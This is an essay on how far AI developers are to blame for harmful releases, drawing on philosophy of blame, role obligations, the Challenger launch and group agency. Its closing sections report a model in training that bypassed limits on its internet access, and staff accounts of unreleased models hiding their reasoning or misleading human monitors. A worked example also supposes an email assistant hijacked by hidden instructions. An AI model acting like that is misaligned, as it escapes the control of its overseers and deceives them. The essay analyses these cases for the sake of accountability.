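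Oimann and Tollon point out in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that Strawson also reversed the usual order of explanation. Philosophers had commonly assumed that who is responsible determines whom we should hold responsible. Strawson thought that our practices of holding people responsible determine who is responsible. One objection is that young children would not become responsible for what they do just because most people started blaming them. Strawson's followers reply that blame has to be fitting as well as common. A person can accept that blame responds to someone's quality of will without taking a side on which explains the other, being responsible or being held responsible.

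In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon says that a person is blameworthy for an act if it shows attitudes that impair the relations others can have with her, and that to blame her is to adjust one's own attitudes accordingly. A hospital that learns its supplier hid a fault may stop trusting anything the supplier says, even if the fault never hurt a patient. As Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Nomy Arpaly holds that an act is blameworthy just in case it results from caring too little about what is morally significant. This includes things like other people's suffering, which a person can care about without thinking of it in moral terms.

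If any of these philosophers is right, judging whether a developer is to blame requires knowing what the people there controlled, what they were aware of and why they acted, as well as facts about the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the kinds of awareness that seem to matter. The director of the heater firm was aware that he was selling heaters with that valve, that the valve could leak, that a leak could poison people, and that he could have replaced it. Philosophers disagree about whether, to be blameworthy, he must also have thought he was acting wrongly or need only have been aware of what made his action wrong.

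Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must have foreseen a harm to be blamed for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the person must have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, while others think a more general belief that someone might get hurt is enough. Suppose a company's directors expect criminals to use its image-recognition program for insurance fraud, release it anyway, and find that stalkers are using it to work out where women live. On the stricter requirement, the directors have an excuse for the stalking. This seems too generous to people who had already accepted that criminals would use the program to harm strangers.

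A developer can be blameworthy for releasing a dangerous product without knowing, strictly speaking, that it is dangerous. In a case of Gideon Rosen's, Dorfman buys powder from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar as arsenic, and puts it in his wife's tea. He believes correctly that the powder is arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because he had no good reason to trust the chemist. He is still as blameworthy as any other poisoner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about wrongness, that someone who believes an act is wrong is not excused by failing to know it. Uncertainty is therefore a weak defence for directors who correctly believed that their product would kill people.

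The evidence of what a developer knew, controlled and cared about is in emails, minutes and test logs, which outsiders seldom see. How sure a critic must be before blaming anyone is a separate question.

### Defining wrongness by blame

Some philosophers tie wrongness and blame more closely together than the example of the heater firms suggests. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we do not call an act wrong unless we think the person ought to be punished for it in some way, if only by his own conscience. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), and Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), developed this into the view that, roughly, an act is wrong if and only if the agent would be blameworthy for doing it without an excuse.

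This thesis allows for blameless wrongdoing. On this view, the firm that released the crude face-recognition system under a minister's threat was not to blame, but the release was still wrong because the firm would have been to blame without the threat. The thesis also distinguishes wrong acts from foolish ones. A company that spends its savings on a game nobody wants to play has made a mistake, but nobody outside the company has reason to resent the release.

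The thesis implies that no one can be blameworthy for something that isn't wrong, but Ishtiyaque Haji argues that people sometimes are, as does Justin Capes in "Blameworthiness without Wrongdoing" (2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haji holds that blame depends on whether a person believes she is doing wrong, not on whether she actually is.

The director who hoped that her safe translation program would mislead refugees may be an example. Another possible example involves a more common motive. A firm has built a chemistry model for students, and its directors believe that it will also give anyone who asks a working recipe for nerve gas. They expect people to die, but they release it because they want the subscriptions. The recipe actually produces a harmless foam. The firm's own laboratory established this beyond doubt, but the directors misread its report. The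 students benefit and nobody is harmed. The release was permissible on both the objective and the prospective view, since neither the facts nor the available evidence counted against it. Yet the directors were willing to let strangers die for money, and nobody was threatening them. If they are blameworthy for the release, the thesis is false.

The example depends on the laboratory report, because if the firm's evidence had pointed to real nerve gas, the release would have been wrong on the prospective view, and the directors would be to blame for an ordinary wrong.

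A defender of the thesis can say that the directors are blameworthy for something other than the release, such as their willingness to kill. This has some appeal, because we would say much the same about a man who sticks pins in a doll hoping to kill his neighbour. But the directors also acted on that willingness by releasing the model. Zimmerman and Neil Levy hold that people incur a distinct kind of guilt when they knowingly defy what they think morality requires, whether or not they are right about what it requires. The defender could also call the release wrong because the directors believed it was, but that means accepting the subjective view and its difficulties.

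The case therefore counts against the thesis, though someone who blames the directors only for their attitudes can still hold it. Either way, a regulator who knew the whole story would have no reason to withdraw the model but would have good reason to keep these directors from being involved in the next one.

Haji and Arpaly would both blame the chemistry firm's directors, but for different reasons. Those reasons lead to opposite verdicts on Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is wronging Jim's owner. Zimmerman, who agrees with Haji, says Huck is blameworthy because he acts on the belief that his act is wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he couldn't put it that way. Paulina Sliwa objects that Huck cannot do the right thing intentionally if he doesn't know what it is. In a modern version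 of the case, an engineer publishes her employer's hidden crash data, convinced that her disloyalty is a serious wrong. It is hard to blame her, which suggests that the directors are to blame for caring too little about the people they expected to kill, rather than for breaking what they took to be a rule.

*Blameworthiness Without Culpability* makes the more radical proposal that people can be blameworthy for accidents in which they neither did wrong nor showed ill will. On this view, blame invites them to acknowledge how their actions have affected someone else's life. This seems to stretch the word "blame" too far. The doctor with the allergic patient may owe the family a visit and an explanation even if she is not at fault.

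### The regress argument

Few harmful releases have villains like the directors of the chemistry firm. More often, the people involved thought at the time that they were doing nothing wrong. In papers published in 1997 and 2004, Zimmerman and Rosen argued that such people are hardly ever to blame. One of Rosen's examples is a surgeon who orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. Applied to her, the argument goes like this:

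1. She didn't know that she was ordering the wrong blood, so she is to blame for ordering it only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. Nobody can decide at will what to believe. She is therefore to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for some earlier act or omission that left her ignorant. Holly Smith, in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983), called this a benighting act. In the surgeon's case it was failing to check the chart.
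3. She is to blame for a benighting act on the same terms as for any other act. If she knew that she ought to check the chart and didn't bother, she is to blame. If it slipped her mind, she was acting from ignorance again, and she is to blame only if she is to blame for that ignorance.
4. However far back one goes, then, blame can start only with something she did in the knowledge that it was wrong.

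Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. If the surgeon knew that she was forgetful and that she ought to ask a colleague to remind her, then her failure to ask was akratic, and her blame can be traced to it. If she had never forgotten a chart before, Rosen thinks she is blameless.

Zimmerman and Rosen go beyond the already surprising conclusion that blame must always originate in an akratic act. Zimmerman says that ignorant wrongdoing rarely has such an origin, although, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concedes that this is an empirical claim and does not try to establish it. Rosen says that we can never be confident of having found an akratic act, because someone who seems to have acted against her judgement may have briefly persuaded herself otherwise or failed to recall what she knew.

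Defenders of this view also apply the argument to ignorance of right and wrong. *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen's (1999) notes for a paper, describes an American father in about 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. He treats his daughters unfairly, but everyone he takes seriously would do the same, and seeing through the prejudice would have required unusual moral insight. Rosen concludes that blaming him is unreasonable. A programmer who has only ever worked at firms that release first and fix things later could offer a similar excuse.

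The notes also describe Bonnie, who steals a taxi from a parent with two children in the rain. She admits it was wrong but says she doesn't much care. Rosen suggests that she is ignorant too, since she doesn't realise how much other people's welfare matters, and that she may be blameless if her ignorance is not her fault. By this reasoning, an executive who knew a release was wrong could escape blame by sincerely thinking that wrongness doesn't count for much. Most philosophers take results like this as a sign that a premise is false, but they disagree about which one.

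Zimmerman requires that a blameworthy person consciously think of the act as wrong while doing it, which is more than the argument needs. People often act on beliefs they are not thinking about. An engineer who has taught his company's safety course for ten years still believes that releasing untested software is wrong, even if he is thinking about lunch when he signs the release form. If only conscious thoughts counted, he could avoid blame by keeping his mind on something else. Without this requirement, more wrongdoing counts as knowing, but that doesn't help with people who lack the belief that the act is wrong.

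### Mr Potter's opinions

FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, first denies that akrasia is so hard to detect. People often know they ought to have the car's brakes checked, but put it off because there are other bills to pay and gamble that nothing will happen. Some admit this afterwards. Others feel guilty at the time or hide what they are doing, which suggests that they know it is wrong. Concealment isn't conclusive evidence, because people may also hide what they think is right. Eric Poehlman, a scientist at the University of Vermont, told a court that falsifying data had come to seem right to him because his staff's salaries depended on grants, so he may have hidden it only because others would disagree. But an executive who hides a test report from the regulator usually has no such explanation of why the regulator's standards are mistaken.

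FitzPatrick's other reply is that ignorance can be culpable even if nobody ever acted against their own judgement. His example is Mr Potter, the rich businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who ruins poor families and sincerely considers this permissible. Potter has had plenty of opportunities to learn better from people in his town who disagree with him, but he dismisses them as naive. On FitzPatrick's account, ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to correct or avoid it, given his abilities and social circumstances, and failed to do so through akrasia or the culpable exercise of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Potter meets this condition. He knows what careful thinking requires, since he would never rely on a single interested party for his market forecasts, but he doesn't apply it to his morals.

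Some developers resemble Potter. A chief executive might demand three independent estimates of next quarter's sales but accept a friend's assurance that the product is safe. He may believe the friend, but he knows from the rest of his work that this is not a reliable way to find things out.

Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect Potter to do better. Potter thinks his critics are foolish, so he sees no reason to listen to them and could improve only by accident. But a man too conceited to read a warning sign also sees no reason to read it, and we still expect him to. FitzPatrick does allow that someone who had never learned to question any of his beliefs might have an excuse. That description fits Levy's version of Potter better than it fits Potter himself.

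Harman objects instead that business ethics is especially hard. FitzPatrick assumes it isn't, and therefore that a businessman like Potter must have been careless in forming his opinions. Harman argues that many businesspeople have considered the objections to ruthless practices, discussed them seriously and still come to the wrong conclusion, and that FitzPatrick's account gives no reason to blame them.

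### A dog in a hot car

George Sher and Randolph Clarke argue that people can be blameworthy for a mere lapse. In Sher's example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in the car while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a few minutes, but a dispute at the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. When she returns, it is unconscious from the heat. She wasn't callous and couldn't have foreseen the dispute, but she still seems blameworthy because she could and should have remembered the dog.

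The obvious objection is that remembering happens to us and isn't something we do, so Alessandra had no control over it. Sher responds by denying that blame requires control. Clarke accepts that it does, but says that her ignorance can be faulty, meaning that it falls below a reasonable standard for someone with her abilities, without her being culpable for it, and that faulty ignorance doesn't excuse her. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that we blame people like Alessandra only because the bad result makes us imagine that they didn't care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites contrary evidence from experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues, in which people's judgements of forgetful agents depended mainly on whether the agents had had a good opportunity to remember.

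This dispute matters less for companies than one might expect. A release manager who forgets to switch on a safety filter during a chaotic launch is like Alessandra, but a launch is planned, and everyone knows people forget things under pressure. A manager who relies on memory for such a step instead of writing a checklist has usually made a mistake before the launch begins.

### Harman on moral ignorance

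Harman points out that ignorance by itself does not excuse anyone. If Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee because she blamelessly believes it is sugar, she is blameless for poisoning him. Alice puts cyanide in Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be cyanide or sugar. Like Anne, she does not know that it is cyanide, but she is plainly to blame, whether or not her uncertainty was her own fault. Ignorance therefore excuses people at most when they hold a false belief that would make their act permissible if it were true.

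Harman also holds that such beliefs do not always excuse. She discusses a businessman who has argued at length with his brother and others about his methods and has sincerely concluded that ruthlessness is good for the economy. She argues that we are morally obliged to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do, so the businessman may be to blame both for his belief and for acting on it, however carefully he formed it. On Arpaly's account of blame, the reason would be that he gives too little weight to the people he hurts, which shows in his opinions as well as his conduct.

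Gunnar Björnsson's example of Wrongheaded Vera, from *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, supports her. Vera knows that there may be a vase outside the museum door but thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it, because it shouldn't be her problem if the museum leaves fragile objects there. If blame had to start from akrasia, she would be blameless unless she had earlier taken what she thought was an unjustifiable risk of reaching the wrong moral conclusion. But she seems blameworthy simply because she cares too little about the damage.

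Rosen would say it is unfair to blame someone who blamelessly believes he is doing nothing wrong. Harman accepts that some people had the bad luck to grow up in circumstances that made them morally bad, but she thinks they are still morally bad. Talbert adds that a person who knowingly hurts others may be treating their interests as worthless, even if he could not reasonably have been expected to see that hurting them is wrong.

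The disagreement is partly about what blame involves. An executive might conclude, after honest reflection, that people too trusting to protect themselves online deserve no protection. Whether he could have been expected to know better matters if blaming him means making him suffer. It matters much less if blame means revising one's relationship with him, as Scanlon describes, because his customers have good reason to stop trusting him however he formed his opinions.

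### Skipping a test

The idea of a benighting act is especially useful for judging releases, because companies can often choose whether to find out about a danger. Suppose a firm has built an AI assistant that reads people's email and pays their bills. There is a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw that would let criminals take it over by hiding instructions in an email, and the resulting thefts would cost 1,000. If the flaw exists, a test has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and the test never gives a false alarm. The engineers could fix a detected flaw at no further cost. Running the test would delay the release, and the delay would cost 10.

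| Choice | Cost of delay | Expected cost of thefts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 0 | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 50 |
| Run the test | 10 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10 | 20 |

The test saves 40 in expected thefts and costs 10, so the firm ought to run it. Skipping it is a fault at the time, whether or not the test would have found anything. The director may sincerely believe on the day of the release that the assistant is safe, but this cannot undo a mistake she made a month earlier. W. K. Clifford made the same point in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) about a shipowner who talked himself out of his doubts about an old ship and then sent it to sea with a clear conscience. Clifford thought the shipowner's sincerity did not excuse him, because he had no right to his belief.

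The duty to test has limits. After a clean result, the probability of a flaw falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.96). A second test, equally good and independent of the first, would then save about 8 and still cost 10, so the firm may skip it. Rosen illustrates this kind of limit with a hiker called Ed, who strays onto private land. Ed ought to look out for signs, as any person of ordinary prudence would, but nobody expects him to search the property records at the municipal office before a walk. Rosen adds that experts who make high-stakes decisions may be at fault for not knowing things that are extremely hard to find out. Higher stakes also change the firm's calculation. If the thefts would cost 10,000, the second test would save about 83, well above its cost of 10.

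These figures show that the director ought to have run the test. Whether she is to blame depends on why she skipped it. If she knew she ought to run it but skipped it to beat a rival to market, even Zimmerman and Rosen would blame her. If she put the chance of a flaw at only 0.5 per cent, she thought the test would save 4 and cost 10. FitzPatrick would ask whether she reached that figure by arrogantly dismissing her engineers' views, while Rosen would excuse her unless she had knowingly neglected to listen to them. If she accepted the 5 per cent but thought that people who let a computer pay their bills should bear the losses themselves, she is in Vera's position, and Harman would blame her. If she simply forgot the test, Sher and Clarke would still blame her, provided that she could have remembered it.

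Most philosophers think the director is to blame for the release as well as for skipping the test, because culpable ignorance is at best a partial excuse. Holly Smith is among those who doubt this. When the director releases an assistant that she sincerely believes to be safe, the release shows no ill will towards anyone. She showed her disregard for the users earlier, when she skipped the test. If that is right, she is no more to blame than another director who skipped the same test and then cancelled the release because the money ran out. Either way, critics of a release should find out when the company decided not to test, since that decision may be the worst thing anyone there did.

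### When no adequate test exists

Sometimes a developer knows that no available test would reveal whether its product is dangerous. Oimann and Tollon describe Andreas Matthias's argument that increasingly autonomous machines create a "responsibility gap", because the people who built them lack the control or knowledge that responsibility requires, and the machines can't be responsible themselves. If lacking that control or knowledge were a general excuse, such a developer couldn't be blamed, and firms could avoid blame by building products they don't understand.

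Harman's example of Alice shows what is wrong with this. The developer believes that the product might be dangerous and that it cannot find out, just as Alice believes that the powder might be cyanide. That is different from falsely believing that the product is safe. Rosen himself grants that uncertainty like Alice's is no excuse. Alexander Guerrero argues more generally that people ought to hold back when they are unsure how much harm an act may do, and that they can be blameworthy for going ahead even if they are not to blame for being unsure. The developer controls whether to release the product, even if it cannot predict or control what the product does.

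Alice has nothing to gain by sweetening Bob's coffee with a powder that may kill him, whereas a developer may have strong reasons for a release. In that case, the developer's uncertainty is one of the facts that decide whether the release is permissible. Without a test, releasing the email assistant to everyone has an expected cost of 50. Suppose the firm could first give it to volunteers making up a twentieth of its customers for a month, and that criminals would certainly exploit any flaw in that time. If there is a flaw, the thefts would cost 50 instead of 1,000, so the trial has an expected cost of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, plus 10 for the delay, or 12.5 in total. A firm that could run this trial but released the assistant to everyone instead could not defend itself by saying that nobody knew how to test it. But a trial works only if the firm can contain the damage and withdraw the product. If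 the danger is that someone will copy the product and use it to start an epidemic, a small release may be as bad as a large one.

Holding the product back may also be dangerous, for example if it is the only promising tool against a disease that is already spreading. Harman allows that a person who acts wrongly under uncertainty may be blameless if she has no option she is sure is permissible. A developer in that position can choose the course that seems least dangerous and be blameless if the outcome is bad, so long as the developer is honest about the uncertainty. A developer that tells customers the product is proven safe, knowing that nobody could have proved it, is deceiving them.

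Blame may also depend on why there is no adequate test. Perhaps nobody could have devised one. But a company that spent three years making its model more powerful and almost no time learning how to examine it caused its own ignorance just as surely as the director who skipped the test.

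## The view that developers are judged by the duties of their role

Someone who judges developers by their role looks at conduct, such as whether a company ran a test, warned its customers or reported an accident. Outsiders can seldom tell whether the people at the company cared about those they endangered, but they can more often find out about conduct of this kind.

A lifeguard who reads a novel throughout her shift has failed in her duty, even if she is fond of the swimmers and nobody gets into difficulty. Her manager can dismiss her, and parents who hear about it can complain. A sunbather reading beside her has done nothing wrong. The lifeguard, unlike the sunbather, took a position that other people depend on, and parents have stopped watching the water because she is there.

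The best reason for judging developers by their role is that other people rely on them to fulfill it. Imagine a hospital that wants a program for reading X-rays. If it bought from a stranger, its own staff would test the program first and would catch nine faulty programs out of ten. Instead, it buys from an established developer that claims to test everything, so it skips its own tests. If the developer has skipped them too, faulty programs reach patients ten times as often as they would if the developer had made no such claim. The developer invited the hospital to rely on it, so it owes the hospital a standard of care, which it breaches by skipping the tests.

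In "Moral Responsibility for Engineers" (1983), Kenneth Alpern derives a strict standard for engineers from ordinary morality. Everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm, and people in a position to contribute to greater harm, or to play a more critical part in it, must take more care than others. On this principle, engineers have the same duty as everyone else, but their position makes it more demanding.

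### Hardimon on role obligations

Michael Hardimon's "Role Obligations" (1994) is the standard philosophical account of the duties that come with a role. In his view, the function of an institutional role determines what its obligations are, and people are bound by those obligations because they hold the role. For example, judges exist to settle disputes fairly, so the role requires hearing both sides, and a particular judge has that duty because she holds the role.

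Hardimon distinguishes contractual roles, such as jobs, which people enter by signing on, from roles such as daughter or citizen, which most people have without choosing them. Someone who takes a job accepts a package of duties without having seen a full list, so a new doctor can't refuse a night call on the ground that nobody mentioned night work. For unchosen roles, Hardimon adds a test of reflective acceptability, which a role passes if people who stepped back and thought about it would agree that somebody ought to occupy it.

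A developer's role is less clearly defined than a judge's, but it has a recognizable function, which is to make a system and hand it to people who mostly can't inspect it. If that function determines a developer's duties, an industry can't abolish a duty by neglecting it, and a critic could say that developers ought to run a certain test even if no developer does.

The function of a duty also helps in judging the makers of the crop-disease app who forgot to file a safety report. If the report exists so that someone else can catch a danger before it reaches farmers, releasing the app without one is a fault in the release. If the report just keeps a register of addresses up to date, failing to file it is only a fault in the paperwork.

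### Where a developer's duties come from

Some duties come from belonging to a profession. Under the first canon of the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." If an employer overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. Principle 2.5 of the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, deals directly with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the system requires "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use," and developers should not deploy it without that. Developers may therefore release unpredictable systems, but only if they can keep monitoring them. This condition is hard to meet for a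 model whose files anyone can download, since the developer can't see what people do with it.

Superior knowledge creates duties even outside the professions. Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that special responsibilities arise because some people are vulnerable to others' choices. A landlord who smells gas in a tenant's flat must tell the tenant, whether or not landlords have a professional code.

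Public commitments add duties. A company that promises to halt development at a certain level of danger gives its customers and rivals reason to rely on the promise. It may revise the promise, as Anthropic has revised its scaling policy, but it then owes fair warning to people who relied on the old version. The law can also impose duties and make vague ones exact, for example by turning "promptly" into "within 72 hours."

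Whatever their source, the duties that matter most for a release are these:

| Duty | What the developer must do | A breach that might hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Look for the dangers that a competent developer would expect | The firm tests a fraud filter only in English, though half its customers write in Spanish. |
| Disclose | Tell users and regulators what the tests found | The published report omits the one test that the product failed. |
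| Monitor | Find out how the product behaves in use | Nobody reads the complaints. |
| Report | Tell the people affected when something has gone wrong | The firm closes a leak but doesn't tell the customers whose files lay open. |
| Stop | Pause or withdraw the product if the firm can't manage the danger | Only one manager can switch the product off, and he is on holiday. |

### What 272 experts expected

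If specialists agreed on who should deal with the dangers of AI, that would be some evidence that the developer's role has settled duties. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries this question in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

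For each of 24 risks, the experts rated how responsible various groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable groups.

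The ratings don't measure duty alone, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single number. An expert might give developers a 5 because they are best able to fix a problem, even if the expert doesn't think they have a duty to fix it. The panel also consisted of people who study AI risk, 79 per cent of them from Europe or North America. The study does show that specialists expect developers to act. That expectation has some relevance, since duties of this kind depend partly on what other people rely on, but it doesn't determine how much testing is enough.

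### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch pad in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. Thiokol made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Each booster was built in sections, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the joints from a launch a year earlier at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and had found soot where gas had blown past a ring. In July 1985 he had warned his managers in a memo that a failure could kill people.

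That evening Thiokol held a telephone conference with NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought the data were inconclusive because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

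Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching. Nobody asked the engineers to vote. One of the managers, Joseph Kilminster, signed the new recommendation because Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, had refused. The NASA officials who gave the final order never heard about the argument. The next morning the shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

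Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas contractors normally had to prove that a launch was safe. The commission also found a pattern that the conference had missed because it concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. The rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four colder flights. If cold had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

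Michael Davis, a philosopher of engineering, asked in "Thinking Like an Engineer" (1991) what Lund did wrong, given that managers are supposed to weigh costs and schedules. He answers that Lund was there as an engineer. Thiokol had other managers, and everyone was relying on its engineering department for an engineering judgement. Davis regards a professional code as a convention that benefits each engineer. If all engineers put safety first, an employer can't get round one who refuses by finding another who will comply. An engineer who enjoys that protection but gives way when it suits him takes advantage of his colleagues. On this reading, Lund broke a duty of his role when he gave way, and would have done so even if the shuttle had returned safely.

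The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this kind of story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, engineers and managers at Thiokol and NASA had found damaged rings, analysed them, concluded that the margin of safety was sufficient, and flown again. Each decision became a precedent for the next, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. By 1986 they counted damage that the original design did not allow for as an acceptable risk, and Thiokol's own engineers had helped to approve it. At the conference, those engineers couldn't quantify their worry, and their listeners expected numbers. When engineers disagreed, managers normally made the decision. Vaughan argues that the participants followed their rules and that doing so led to the disaster.

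Vaughan's history shows that focusing on Lund is too narrow, but it doesn't show that he was right to change his mind. He had no new evidence after the half-hour break, only a different question from Mason. The history is a bigger problem for anyone who defines role duties by custom, because people can do everything their colleagues expect of them and still launch an unsafe rocket. Hardimon's appeal to function avoids this problem, since the function of an engineering review is to find out whether the rocket is safe. A developer that only compares each new model with its last one could gradually accept more risk, as the people Vaughan studied did.

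### Many hands

Mulloy pressed for a launch, Mason changed the question, Lund gave way, Kilminster signed, and officials who knew nothing of the dispute gave the order. In "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands" (1980), Dennis Thompson pointed out that when many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Saeri and colleagues fear that responsibility for AI, shared by many organizations, may similarly end up with none of them.

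Thompson judges each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Thompson rejects simply blaming whoever is at the top, which at NASA would mean the officials who had not heard the objections. Thompson also rejects blaming the whole organization, which would treat Boisjoly and Mason as equally responsible. Several people may be responsible for the same outcome, and holding one more person responsible does not reduce the responsibility of the rest.

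Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, takes a similar approach to machines. In one of her examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents out of their chairs. One resident phrases his wishes oddly, a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders, which nobody foresaw. In Porter's view, the people who chose to use the robot in the home delegated a task to it, and so did the people who designed it and approved it for that purpose. The injury is therefore attributable to both groups. They are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose did not justify exposing residents to the risk. On this view, a developer cannot pass all the responsibility to its customer, but the view does not settle how to divide the blame among the developer's own staff.

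### Whether a company can be to blame

Christian List and Philip Pettit think that blaming individuals may leave something out. Their argument in *Group Agency* (2011) starts from a puzzle about voting. In one version, a company with three directors will release a product if and only if it is both hard to misuse and hard to steal.

| | Hard to misuse? | Hard to steal? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
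| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions and applies its rule, the company releases a product that two of its three directors think it should withhold. If the board votes on the release itself, the company withholds the product even though, for each condition, most directors think the product meets it. To be consistent, the company has to form judgements that don't simply follow its members' views. List and Pettit conclude that such a group can be an agent in its own right, and that it is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the reasons on each side and controls what it does. They add that if nobody held groups responsible, people could organize themselves so that harm occurred and no one was to blame.

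Manuel Velasquez, in "Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility" (2003), objects that a corporation acts only through its members, and that blaming the corporation lets them escape blame. The directors in the table chose their voting rule and could have stopped the release when they saw what it produced. Amy Sepinwall objects that a company can't feel guilt, so it isn't an appropriate target for blame. Stephanie Collins answers in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) that an organization consists of its members and can be morally self-aware through them when they act in their roles. That may be true of a board that recognizes what it has done, but it is harder to believe of a company in which only a junior press officer feels ashamed.

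Much of this need not be settled to judge a release. A company can owe its customers a test just as it owes its landlord rent, and a critic needs no theory of the corporate mind to show that it didn't run the test. The theory matters when the critic also blames the company. Even then, the individuals still matter. Collins argued in *Group Duties* (2019) that when an organization has a duty, its members have duties to use their positions to get the organization to fulfil it.

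### Robinson's charge against OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. In a passage that *The Indian Express* quotes, he wrote that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed." During his three and a half years there, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which governs how OpenAI manages severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

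Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he said it "guarantees periodic failures" and that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In one of his examples, described in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a model in training bypassed the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model off automatically, as it should have.

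OpenAI rejected the criticism. Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company also pointed to tighter security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. The reply has some substance, because OpenAI had paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

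Principle 2.5 of the ACM code might even seem to favour OpenAI, since iterative deployment is a way of reassessing risk while a system is in use. But Robinson argues that losing control of a very capable model might leave no chance to repair anything, so a pause after the failure would come too late. If he is wrong about that danger, iterative deployment looks much more like ordinary engineering. His examples show that particular safeguards failed, but they can't show how likely the irreversible failure is, and his dispute with OpenAI depends mostly on that likelihood.

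### What employees owe

Robinson published his criticism after leaving, which for years could cost former staff their vested shares. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* says the company required departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements to keep those shares. The practice became public in 2024 because one departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign.

Others speak anonymously. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* quoted a source on "real concern" among researchers in the laboratories. A longer Axios report in November drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some of these models had concealed their reasoning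 or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that several employees thought executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and would put profit first.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed training a recent model to strengthen security. It also reports that the employees disagreed, with some thinking that the companies could fix the problems and others wanting to stop training new models altogether. Outsiders can't check anonymous fears, but an executive who has heard them from her own staff can no longer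 claim that she wasn't warned.

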